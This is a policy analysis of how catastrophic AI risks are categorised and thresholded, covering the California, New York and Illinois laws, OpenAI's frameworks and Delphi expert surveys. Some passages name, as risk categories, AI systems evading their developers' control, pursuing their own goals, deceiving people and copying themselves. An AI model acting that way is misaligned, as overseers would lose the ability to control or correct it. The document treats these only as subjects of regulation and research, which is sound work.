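Suppose the survey had split its combined category of weapons and cyberattacks into three. Every expert who chose the combined category would choose the part that worried them most and keep their other two choices. The figures for the three parts are invented.

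| Category | Share of experts, original list | Share of experts, divided list |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% | Not offered |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Cyberattacks | Not offered | 12.0% |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Not offered | 10.0% |
| Autonomous weapons | Not offered | 4.8% |

Power centralisation now has a clear lead, although no expert has changed their mind. One of the three parts would have needed to keep about 88 per cent of the original votes to stay ahead of it.

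The division could also have the opposite effect, because experts who were very worried about weapons might use two of their three choices on them and drop something else. If all these experts chose cyberattacks and biological weapons, each of those two risks would get at least 26.8 per cent.

Merging categories can also change the ranking. In the real survey, 22.1 per cent of experts chose disinformation and 21.6 per cent chose the closely related "loss of consensus reality", in which people no longer agree on basic facts. A combined category would have ranked above weapons and cyberattacks if more than about a fifth of the experts who chose loss of consensus reality had not chosen disinformation.

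How risks are divided also affects whether they meet a minimum probability. Under a rule that keeps any risk with at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, three independent risks with a 7 per cent chance each would all be left out, but a single category containing all three would be kept, with a chance of nearly 20 per cent. Someone who wants a risk off the list may therefore be able to remove it by splitting it into smaller ones, so standard-setters should agree on the categories before they see any ranking.

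The main practical advantage of broad categories is that firms have less to write and readers have less to read. If a standard requires five answers about each of 24 risks, a firm must write 120 answers, and dividing every risk into three raises that to 360. Saeri and colleagues kept their categories broad for a similar reason, because their experts were already rating the risks under two scenarios and for many industries and types of organisation. A broad category can also cover a new kind of cyberattack without an amendment to the standard.

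The argument for narrow categories is that broad ones let firms say little about particular risks. Under "weapons and cyberattacks", a firm could write ten pages about malware and one sentence about pathogens, and still claim to have covered the subject. If another firm did the reverse, a reader would learn little by comparing the two reports. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the category includes both national programmes for autonomous weapons and individuals misusing ordinary AI tools.

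A reasonable compromise is to divide a category when its parts need different tests or safeguards. Cyberattacks and biological weapons clearly need different tests, since a firm needs security specialists for one and biologists for the other. Two kinds of online fraud may be able to share the same tests and safeguards. The standard can keep a single broad heading for readers, as long as it requires firms to answer separately for each part.

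### Cases that fit two categories

"Dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks" overlap. Saeri and colleagues explain that "dangerous capabilities" covers what an AI system is able to do, such as deceive people, design weapons or copy itself, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the system's own aims, while "weapons and cyberattacks" covers people using AI to do harm. They accept that an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both.

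The overlap arises partly because the Repository's team began with one category for AI systems that pursue their own goals, then separated how a system behaves from what it can do. The underlying documents also present humans as the cause in 76 per cent of the entries on weapons and cyberattacks, but AI systems as the cause in 90 per cent of those on dangerous capabilities.

A database can handle the overlap by putting each entry in the best-fitting category, but in a reporting standard the overlap can mislead readers. Suppose two developers both test whether their models can guide a novice through making a pathogen. One reports the result under weapons and the other under dangerous capabilities. Anyone comparing the two sections on weapons would think that the second developer had not run the test. If both developers reported the test in both sections, their reports would be longer but no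 more informative. Readers also cannot add the experts' probabilities of catastrophe for the two categories, because some catastrophes count towards both.

The standard can resolve much of the overlap between categories by specifying where to put cases that fit more than one. It might put all tests of whether a model can help with weapons under "weapons" and reserve "dangerous capabilities" for abilities, such as deception and self-copying, that fit nowhere else on the list. Readers who look in the wrong section would then need only a cross-reference.

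### Harms, capabilities and background conditions

The Repository's categories also describe different kinds of thing. Discrimination is a harm, while dangerous capabilities are features of a system that might lead to harm. "Competitive dynamics" describes a condition of the industry, in which developers or states race one another and become more likely to release unsafe systems.

Ranking these risks against each other mixes causes with the harms they lead to. Experts in the Delphi study said that racing makes the most severe risks more likely, so some of its high rating may come from harms listed separately.

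It is also unclear what a single firm should report about competitive dynamics. No firm can give a reliable account of a race between countries, and a firm asked about competition would probably write about its rivals. Saeri and colleagues found that almost no large company acknowledged this risk. Companies may prefer not to admit to it, but they may also have had no obvious way to describe it as their own.

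A standard could ask about the firm's conduct instead:

- How many days did safety testers have with the final model before its release, and how many did they have with the previous one?
- Did the firm release the model before it had finished the tests it had planned?
- Does its safety policy allow weaker safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model first?
- Who could have delayed the release for safety reasons, and did anyone ask them to?

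A shorter testing period does not prove that a firm tested less thoroughly, because its tests may have become faster. But the firm knows the answers, an auditor could check most of them, and readers could compare them between firms. The same approach works for "governance failure", another of the 24 categories, where a firm can disclose which safety bills it lobbied against even though it can't report on whether governments regulate AI well.

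Deleting background conditions would make the list tidier but remove a risk that experts consider among the most severe. Rewriting them as questions about conduct keeps the subject on the list and gives each firm something it can answer.

### What the categories leave out

AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems can themselves be harmed, is one of the Repository's 24 categories, though only two of the 74 documents mention it. The Delphi study included it, but none of the ten kinds of harm on its severity scale applied to AI systems. Experts were told to adapt the scale's column on human and civil rights, and several said their ratings reflected confusion about the question. Saeri and colleagues therefore left AI welfare out of their charts and warned against reading its low ratings as a judgement that it is unimportant.

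Harm to animals has no category, so a panel using this list could not have chosen it as a top concern. The closest category is environmental harm, which the Repository defines mainly by energy use, materials and carbon emissions. The Delphi study's severity scale did not directly include animals either, and the researchers say they probably undercounted risks to animals as a result.

The Delphi study and the study of company disclosures both use the Repository's 24 categories, and several of the same researchers worked on all three. If a risk is missing from the Repository, or fits poorly in a broad category, the later studies are likely to have the same problem. Standard-setters can partly guard against this by asking panel members what is missing before asking them to rank anything.

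## Setting a threshold of harm

The Repository's 24 categories range from unfair discrimination to weapons that could kill millions, so a law about disasters needs a way to narrow them. The laws in California, New York and Illinois treat a risk as catastrophic only if it comes from a listed cause and meets a harm threshold, which is a minimum number of casualties or amount of damage.

Each condition excludes some risks that meet the other. Suppose a model that advises nurses might give the wrong drug doses and kill 60 patients in a day. That is enough deaths, but bad medical advice is not a listed cause, so these laws don't require the developer to assess the risk. If a model could instead give expert help with a chemical weapon that could injure ten people at most, the cause would be listed but the harm would be too small to meet the threshold.

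### The definition in the three state laws

The table compares the enacted Californian text with the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Act that the Illinois General Assembly passed. The Californian text comes from *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

| Element | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
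|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | "A foreseeable and material risk" | Same | Same |
| Developer's part in the harm | Its "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will "materially contribute" | Same | Same |
| Casualties | Death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people | Same | Same |
| Or damage | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | Same | Same |
| Number of events | "A single incident" | Same | Same |
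| Cause: weapons | "Expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Same | Same |
| Cause: unsupervised conduct | Conduct with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft (including by false pretence) if a human did it | Same | Same |
| Cause: loss of control | Evading the control of the developer or user | Same | Same |
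| Exclusions | Information available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model; lawful federal activity; harm involving other software to which the model did not materially contribute | Same | Same |

The three texts differ only in how the drafters wrote numbers and punctuation.

The statute's definition requires both the harm and one of the three causes. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the casualty figure and the three causes as if they were four alternatives. On that reading, any expert help with a weapon would be catastrophic, however little harm could follow.

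The laws don't define "foreseeable and material" numerically. One firm might consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mass-casualty attack material while another dismissed it, and neither would be plainly wrong. New York's original bill set a stricter test, that harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a pandemic would fail that test, though most people would call it material. The amended Act adopted California's term. It also specified that the harm must come from a single incident, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

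### Where California's list came from

Most of the causes are older than SB 53. In 2024 the California Legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have required their developers to write safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. It would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm".

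SB 1047 defined critical harm by three main causes: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; and conduct by a lightly supervised model that would be a crime if a human did it. Harm from weapons had to amount to "mass casualties". For the other two causes, $500 million of damage was also enough. The definition also covered other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

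SB 53 keeps versions of all three causes and adds loss of control as a fourth. It replaces "mass casualties" with a number and doubles the dollar amount. It also drops the final clause, so the list is closed. Developers can now tell which causes count, but covering a new kind of disaster would require an amendment, because the law's yearly review considers which models and developers it covers rather than which risks.

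When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that a law focused on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, and he wanted regulation based more firmly on evidence. He then asked a group of experts to propose a framework. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the group, which published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025.

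The legislature drew on this report mainly for the kind of duty to impose. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* lists the group's near-term priorities as transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and SB 53 contains all three. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) also traces the law's general approach to the report. Under that approach, firms design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government checks it. Cuéllar helped write both *Trust but Verify* and the report, so its account is informed but not independent.

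The report also recommended that policymakers concentrate on "marginal risk", the risk that foundation models add to those already posed by older technologies such as search engines. Two analyses by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, both titled *SB 53* (2025) and written in July and September, present the bill's definition as an application of this test. In their example, a search engine might lead someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, whereas a frontier model could also guide that person through making a new one. The exclusion for publicly available information follows the same reasoning.

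But the marginal-risk test cannot explain the whole list. Most of the causes were in SB 1047 a year before the group reported, and the committee itself describes risks that might pass the test but are missing from the bill's definition. In its September analysis, the committee cites research in which chatbots were more persuasive than humans, particularly when they had personal information about the people they were talking to. It warns that a few powerful actors could use such systems to sway large parts of the population. It also describes how one flaw in a widely used model could disrupt healthcare or finance.

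The definition changed again during the summer.

| Element | Draft of July 2025 | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties | More than 100 people | More than 50 people |
| Damage | $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |
| Number of events | A "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts the attack or assists in it | The model attacks with no meaningful human oversight |
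| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with "limited human intervention" | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight |

The committee says legislators narrowed the bill in several ways to address opponents' concerns. Its list of amendments omits a late change that widened the bill by halving the casualty figure. Another late amendment stops a fall in share prices from counting as lost property. Without it, a one-day fall in the stock market after a model's failure might have met the $1 billion threshold without any other damage.

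### Four losses of $2 billion

Some hypothetical cases show the effect of the summer's edits. In each, a frontier model contributes to a $2 billion loss and nobody is hurt.

| Case | Draft of July 2025 | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| A model that nobody is supervising attacks a bank and destroys $2 billion of property | Counts | Counts |
| Criminals plan and direct the same attack, and use a model to write the malware | Counts | Probably does not count |
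| A model that nobody is supervising runs a scam for a year, and ten million people lose $200 each | Probably counts | Doubtful |
| Over a year, a model manipulates ten million people into each spending $200 on a legal but worthless product | Does not count | Does not count |

The bank loses the same amount whether or not criminals are directing the model. But if they are, the attack probably falls outside the enacted definition, which lists a cyberattack as a cause only when the model acts without meaningful oversight. This gap is surprising because the law's opening findings mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking". A developer that read the definition literally could test only whether its model attacks computers by itself, and not how much it helps a human attacker.

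The year-long scam has a listed cause, theft by false pretence, so the outcome depends on whether it is a "single incident", which the laws do not define. A state attorney could argue that one model following one plan is one incident, however many victims there are. The developer could answer that the legislature removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct", which fit a long fraud, from the July draft. The developer's argument seems stronger.

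When the model manipulates people into buying a worthless but legal product, the developer does not need that argument. The manipulation is not a crime, so the harm has no listed cause, and restoring the July wording would not cover it.

Cyberattacks can raise the same counting problem. Suppose a model uses one software flaw to break into 40 hospitals over a month and does $50 million of damage at each. This could count as one incident costing $2 billion or as 40 incidents, each far below the threshold. A developer assessing the risk in advance has to choose, and it has an obvious incentive to count 40 incidents so that it doesn't have to disclose the risk.

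There is some reason to treat a sudden loss as worse than a spread-out one of the same size. If a large bank stops working, other firms may fail with it, while most people can absorb a loss of $200. But many cannot, and taking $2 billion from ten million households may well do more harm than taking it from one insured company. Small losses are also harder to notice. Someone who loses $200 may never report it or learn that an AI system was involved, so a year could pass before anyone added up the total. That seems a reason to want the developer's own information about such risks, since few others can see them.

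### OpenAI's criteria and the removal of persuasion

Firms also use thresholds when they decide for themselves which risks to track. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities in its models, dates from December 2023. It covered cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, model autonomy, and persuasion, meaning the use of a model to convince people to change their beliefs. It graded persuasion from low to critical, as it did the other risks.

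The second version, from April 2025, sets five criteria that a capability must meet before OpenAI tracks it in this way:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable route from the capability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the capability.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach the company's own threshold.
- **Net new:** people could not already bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, without frontier AI.
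- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the harm strikes at once, or becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is 40 times the casualty threshold and 200 times the financial threshold in California's SB 53. An unsupervised cyberattack that destroyed $50 billion of property would count as catastrophic under SB 53 but fall below OpenAI's threshold.

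The new version of OpenAI's framework no longer tracked persuasion. Andrew Maynard, who studies how organisations handle risk, traces the category's history in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 preprint from Future of Being Human. According to Maynard, OpenAI said that such risks did not fit the criteria for a framework about specified severe harms, and that it would address them through its usage policies and misuse investigations.

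The explanation is reasonable on the framework's own terms. Researchers can measure whether a chatbot changes someone's mind in an experiment, but that is far from showing that it could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Propaganda is also much older than AI, and it usually works over months. The hardest case for OpenAI is a close election. If manipulation decided the result, the harm could be impossible to reverse, which would satisfy the last criterion, but it would still be unclear how to express it in deaths or dollars.

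Maynard accepts that OpenAI's remaining controls on persuasion were real, but he is concerned that they were discretionary. The company no longer published thresholds for persuasion or committed in advance to a response. Outsiders also lost the dated record of its thinking that successive versions of the framework had provided.

OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet new legal duties in California and the European Union. One of the framework's categories is harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting what people believe and do at scale. It includes influence operations and election interference, so it covers much of what the persuasion category had covered. OpenAI describes its work on harmful manipulation as exploratory and less developed than its work on other risks.

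Maynard sees little sign that manipulation had become more likely during the intervening year. He thinks the list changed because regulators had begun to influence it. That is persuasive, but California and the EU probably did not have equal influence. SB 53 covers manipulation only if it amounts to one of the listed crimes and the harm comes from a single incident. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to always assess the risk of harmful manipulation. If OpenAI had been answering only to California, it could have left manipulation out.

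### Maynard's four filters

Maynard compares safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He identifies four filters that decide which risks tend to survive when a company writes its own framework. A risk is more likely to survive if the firm can test for it (measurability), if the worst outcome is dramatic (severity), if somebody can check the firm's work (auditability), and if managing it does not put the firm at a disadvantage against its rivals (competitive cost). Risks that fail become "orphan risks", which may be important to society but are not covered by any company's safety process. He calls the gap between the risks a company selects and those regulators select for it the "safety differential".

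His main evidence is that companies write fluently about harmful manipulation when the law requires it but leave it out of most of their voluntary frameworks. This is better evidence than a list of omissions because it compares how the same firms treat the same risk under different rules. It suggests that they knew enough to write about manipulation all along.

It is weaker evidence for the four filters. Maynard derived them from the documents, so their fit with the documents is unsurprising. Two of them, measurability and severity, are among OpenAI's published criteria and may be enough to explain why persuasion disappeared. Competitive cost is the most interesting filter and the hardest to establish from this kind of source, since a company that dropped a risk to keep up with its rivals probably wouldn't write that down. Internal drafts or interviews with former employees would be better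 evidence.

The study is also small, with four companies and one author, and it is a preprint. Maynard says he spent two days drafting a first version with Anthropic's model Fable 5, was dissatisfied, and rewrote it over three days without the model. Anthropic is one of the four companies compared, which is a little awkward, but the documents are public, so anyone can check what he reports about them.

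Other researchers could test the filters with fairly little effort. They could ask several people who had not read the frameworks to score each of the Repository's 24 risks on the four filters, then check whether the scores predicted which risks the companies had included. If severity alone predicted the choices as well as all four filters together, the competitive cost filter would start to look unnecessary.

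### Who gains from a high threshold, and what it misses

Under the July draft's threshold, the bill would capture "only the most dire situations", in the committee's words, and the threshold's supporters would count this as a strength. A developer has to know what it must assess before it can be blamed for not assessing it. "More than 50 people" is much easier to apply than "serious harm to society", even if nobody can be sure in advance how many people an attack would kill.

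Thresholds also focus attention on irreparable harm. Someone who loses a job offer to a biased hiring tool can complain or sue, and the employer can change the tool. Victims of an engineered pathogen have no comparable remedy, so it makes sense to require the developer's assessment beforehand. Covering each extra risk also requires more tests and more specialists. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* says New York's bill covers a narrow set of severe risks and leaves bias and effects on workers to future legislation. A bill that tried to cover everything at once might not have passed, as the veto of SB 1047 suggests, although Newsom's objections to that bill were not mainly about its list of harms.

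Critics of thresholds object that some serious harms do not happen as a single event. A gradual loss of trust in what people read, or a slow concentration of power in a few companies, could affect everyone in a country without causing 50 casualties in any one incident. Lowering the figure to 20 or five would not help, because the threshold would still count only harm from a single incident with a listed cause.

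The promise of later legislation is only a partial answer. Singer and colleagues explain that SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy, since legislators must otherwise choose between acting too early on little information and acting too late. Developers will produce that evidence for the risks inside the definition, but SB 53 does not require them to produce any about manipulation in general. A legislature that took up manipulation in 2029 might therefore know little more about it than California's did in 2025.

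One remedy would be to add up all the losses that a model contributed to over 12 months through the same kind of conduct, which would cover the scam with ten million victims. But an annual total alone would also cover harms that don't call for a catastrophic risk assessment. For example, a billing error that cost each of 100 million users $11 would pass the $1 billion mark. The law would have to rely more on its list of causes to exclude such cases, and legislators would have to decide whether legal manipulation belongs on that list. It would also be difficult to show that a model had caused ten million separate small losses.

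A lighter duty might suit diffuse harms better. The full set of assessments and incident reports could still apply only to risks above the threshold, while for a few named subjects, such as manipulation, developers would only have to publish what they tested and found. OpenAI's treatment of manipulation in 2026, which was exploratory but public, is already close to this. The lighter duty would take far less work than a full assessment, and it would restore the dated record that disappeared in 2025.

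Even with a precise threshold, someone must estimate whether a model creates a material risk of killing more than 50 people. Under the state laws, the developer makes the first estimate for its own product.

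## Asking a panel of experts

Standard-setters who don't want to rely on a developer's estimate of its own product can ask outside experts. Combining the experts' answers is hard. If they discuss a risk as a group, the most senior or confident may sway the rest, but if they answer separately, they can't learn from what their colleagues know.

The Delphi method lets experts discuss a question without meeting. Organisers send every expert the same questions, and the experts answer alone and explain their reasons. The organisers then show everyone how the group answered and why, without naming anyone, and each expert can revise their answers. After one or more further rounds, the organisers apply a rule to decide where the panel agrees. Researchers have used the method for more than half a century, according to *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025), which proposes an updated version.

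Anonymity makes it easier for experts to change their minds and gives fame less influence over the debate. Exchanging reasons also helps to separate real disagreement from confusion. Two experts might rate "loss of control" very differently because one is picturing a system that copies itself across the internet and the other a factory robot that won't switch off. Reading each other's comments should reveal the difference.

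### Choosing the panel and running the rounds

Organisers first have to decide who counts as an expert. Saeri and colleagues required either two years' work in a relevant role or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk, and about 84 per cent of their 272 panellists met both conditions. The panellists came from 37 countries, and most worked at universities or other research organisations. Only nine of the 227 who described their employer worked at a frontier AI company.

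Lawyers, security engineers and philosophers can all meet these conditions, but few of them could judge all 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues therefore asked members to rate only the risks they knew about. The average member claimed expertise in about eight. Lack of transparency had the most self-declared experts (163) and environmental harm the fewest (34). Limiting the ratings in this way keeps out uninformed guesses, but specialists may be the people most worried about their own subject.

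Every member considered the full list of 24 risks only when asked about their top concerns. Saeri and colleagues did not ask members to rank all 24, because ordering that many is tiring and the order near the bottom means little.

The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. In September, members gave their ratings and could add reasons. In the later rounds, they saw bar charts of the group's answers, other members' unsigned comments and a summary of those comments. Their own earlier answers were already filled in. This saved them a lot of work, since each risk required 28 ratings of who was vulnerable and who was responsible, as well as answers about severity, but it also made it easiest to leave their answers unchanged.

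An AI system wrote at least some of the summaries. For the risk that AI systems pursue their own goals, members saw a one-paragraph summary of 12 comments. According to the summary, some experts thought such harm was unlikely but could be sudden and catastrophic, while others thought it was implausible with current systems. Members could open the full comments underneath, a sensible precaution because one paragraph may influence everyone's next answer.

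Some organisers end a study when answers stop changing between rounds. Saeri and colleagues considered using this stability as their test of consensus, but thought readers would find it harder to interpret. They ended their study after three rounds, and 214 panel members completed all three.

### The severity scale

For each risk, members estimated how much harm it would cause over the five years to September 2030. Each member spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, so someone who expected moderate harm but feared a disaster could express both.

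The scale covered ten areas of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and environmental damage. The table gives the levels for three of them.

| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | No effect, or slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
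| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

In this study, "catastrophic" harm means more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to something like democracy or privacy. The financial threshold was originally $10 billion, but six experts who tested the survey found that too low because some estimates put current damage above it. After the threshold was raised, a $50 billion loss did not fit any of the survey's levels.

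California's SB 53 uses "catastrophic" for much smaller events. An attack that killed 60 people could be catastrophic under the statute but would be only "substantial" on the panel's scale, two levels below the top. The panel's scale is broader in one respect, because the harm need not come from a single incident. One member argued that losses from biased AI decisions in areas like recruitment, insurance and lending would be hard to keep under $20 billion a year. Over five years, such losses would reach the study's $100 billion threshold, even if no single decision came near SB 53's threshold. A legislator therefore cannot treat the panel's probability of catastrophe as the probability of the events SB 53 covers.

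Saeri and colleagues summarised the answers by average probability of catastrophe and by mean severity. To calculate mean severity, they multiplied each level's number by the share of points it received and added up the results. The two measures can give different rankings, as these invented experts show.

| Level | Expert A's points | Expert B's points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | 5 | 0 |
| 2. Minor | 15 | 5 |
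| 3. Substantial | 30 | 50 |
| 4. Severe | 30 | 35 |
| 5. Catastrophic | 20 | 10 |
| **Mean severity** | **3.45** | **3.50** |

Expert B has the higher mean, but Expert A thinks a catastrophe is twice as likely as Expert B does. For a law about disasters, Expert A's answer is more worrying.

### What the panel expected

Members answered the severity question under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments continue what they already do but add no new safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept these descriptions short, so members may have had different policies in mind.

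These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

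The choice of summary statistic also affects which risks rank highest. The panel put the chance of catastrophe from AI systems pursuing their own goals at about 17 per cent, well above the figure for false information, but that risk is not in the top five because its mean was lower. It is also the closest match to loss of control, which all three state laws list. A standard-setter who copied the five highest means would include chatbots that mislead people by accident and leave out AI systems that escape their developers' control.

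Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The 18 include the five in the table, AI systems pursuing their own goals, governance failure, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. A threshold of 10 per cent would therefore remove only six candidates from the list.

The risks are not independent, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the press release for the study, warns against combining their figures. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85 per cent, but that calculation doesn't apply here. If the panel is right about each risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is at least 21.5 per cent, the highest single figure. The panel's answers are not enough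 to work out how much higher it is.

With pragmatic mitigations, every risk became less severe, but all 24 still had at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. Five stayed above 10 per cent, three of them at 12 per cent (dangerous capabilities; weapons and cyberattacks; environmental harm) and two at 11 per cent (power centralisation; inequality and unemployment). Saeri and colleagues describe 10 per cent as a reference point for comparing risks. Exactly which risks exceed it matters little, because none would exceed a threshold of 13 per cent.

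The size of each fall may be more useful to a standard-setter. The chance of catastrophe fell by more than half for competitive dynamics and by about two-fifths for power centralisation. Members who commented on power centralisation argued that the companies building AI are also best placed to capture its benefits, and that technical safeguards do little to change this. If they are right, readers of a developer's account of its safeguards would probably learn more about weapons than about the distribution of wealth.

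Saeri and colleagues are cautious about this inference. The risks with the largest falls mostly started high, so they had more room to fall, and the study cannot separate that effect from a belief that these risks are easier to reduce. Room to fall doesn't explain everything, though, because weapons and cyberattacks started higher than competitive dynamics but fell by a smaller proportion.

### When a panel has reached consensus

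These severity results are averages, not a consensus in the sense of agreement that meets a stated numerical rule. An average of 12 per cent could come from 50 experts who all said 12 per cent, or from 25 who said 1 per cent and 25 who said 23 per cent. Saeri and colleagues applied no consensus rule to severity because members gave a spread of probabilities, which standard rules do not fit.

They did apply a consensus rule to the ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, which used a five-point scale. Under the rule in the main text, a panel has reached consensus if at least 90 per cent of ratings are within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent are exactly on it. The median is the middle rating when all of them are put in order.

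Suppose 50 experts rate how responsible developers are for a risk, and then three of them lower their rating from five to four.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of five | 32 | 29 |
| Ratings of four | 14 | 17 |
| Ratings of three | 4 | 4 |
| Median | 5 | 5 |
| Within one point of the median | 46 of 50 (92%) | 46 of 50 (92%) |
| Exactly on the median | 32 of 50 (64%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |
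| Consensus? | Yes | No |

The panel's opinion has hardly changed, and every expert still gives developers at least moderate responsibility. But a report that gave only the verdict would change from "consensus" to "no consensus". Standard-setters should therefore publish the full spread of ratings alongside the verdict.

Whether a panel reaches consensus depends as much on the wording of the rule as on the ratings. The study's supplement requires only more than 50 per cent of ratings to fall on the median, and its chart captions mention only the 90 per cent condition. The invented panel, with 29 fives, fails the 60 per cent rule but would pass under either alternative. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* lists inconsistent definitions of consensus as a weakness of expert panels generally. A standard-setter can avoid suspicion by fixing the rule in writing before the first round.

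The real panel reached consensus in 81 per cent of cases where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14 per cent where it was "moderately vulnerable". The 90 per cent condition cannot explain this difference, because it is easier to meet in the middle of the scale. Ratings of two, three and four all count as close to three, whereas only four and five count as close to five. The scale's upper limit may still have increased agreement slightly, because members who would have given a rating above five could not do so.

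### Who the panel held responsible

Members rated the responsibility of actors in seven roles, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines. The roles range from developers of general-purpose models to people who never use AI but are affected by its decisions. Responsibility combined how much an actor should lead efforts against the risk, whether it has the skills and resources to help, and how much it contributes to the harm.

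Developers of general-purpose models, governments, regulators and standards bodies received median responsibility ratings of four or five for nearly all the risks. The panel rated users and the wider public most vulnerable, but gave the public only two or three for responsibility on most risks. Members reasoned that ordinary people can do little to reduce the danger and that the best place to intervene is where companies design the models.

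Some experts disagreed. One compared AI to a knife and argued that if the law blamed manufacturers for stabbings, they would make blunt knives, and determined attackers would switch to clubs. That is a fair objection to making developers liable for everything their users do, but it has less force against disclosure, since a developer can publish what it knows about misuse without making its model less useful.

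The ratings support requiring frontier developers to report on risks, as the state laws do. They help much less in choosing which risks firms should report, because the panel held developers highly responsible for nearly every risk on the list. The ratings also suggest that firms' reports will not be enough for some risks. If governments share the main responsibility for a risk such as governance failure, the public also needs to know what governments are doing about it.

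### Appointed groups and advisory committees

Officials often appoint a small group to write a report or a draft, as California did after the veto of SB 1047. People who work together for months can settle definitions, test exceptions against examples and draft text that a legislature can use. A Delphi panel cannot do that, because its members answer questions somebody else has written. But readers of an appointed group's report usually see the agreed text and little of the argument behind it, and nobody can check whether different leaders would have produced a different report.

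An advisory committee that votes in public leaves a clearer record. When the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee adopted its recommendation on AI, the public could see that two members had voted against it. But committee members know one another and will meet again, which may discourage some from dissenting over a minor point. They also vote on a whole package, so the vote reveals little about which parts they liked.

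Another option is to look for disagreement deliberately. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a two-round "Policy Delphi" of 29 European AI experts, held in mid-2024. The organisers used the first round to find the issues on which the experts disagreed most, including the risks of AI and gaps in EU rules. They then graded agreement as high, medium or low. With these grades, a small change of opinion near a boundary would move a result by one grade, whereas with a single cut-off it could turn agreement into no agreement. For a list of risks, knowing where experts disagree could be as useful as knowing where they agree, because firms are most likely to contest the entries that experts dispute.

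These methods can also be combined. An appointed group could draft the categories, a Delphi panel could rate them, and the group could then use the ratings and dissenting comments to write the duty.

### A single-round survey on safeguards

The easiest method is to survey the experts once. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on how well each of 27 safeguards would work against four systemic risks that the EU's AI Act mentions: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

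The researchers compiled the list of safeguards from a literature review, relying partly on their own judgement. They began with 37 measures, asked 15 people at a conference workshop to rate them, and cut the list to 27. In the main survey, experts rated how far they agreed that each measure would reduce each risk and chose their preferred combination of up to ten measures.

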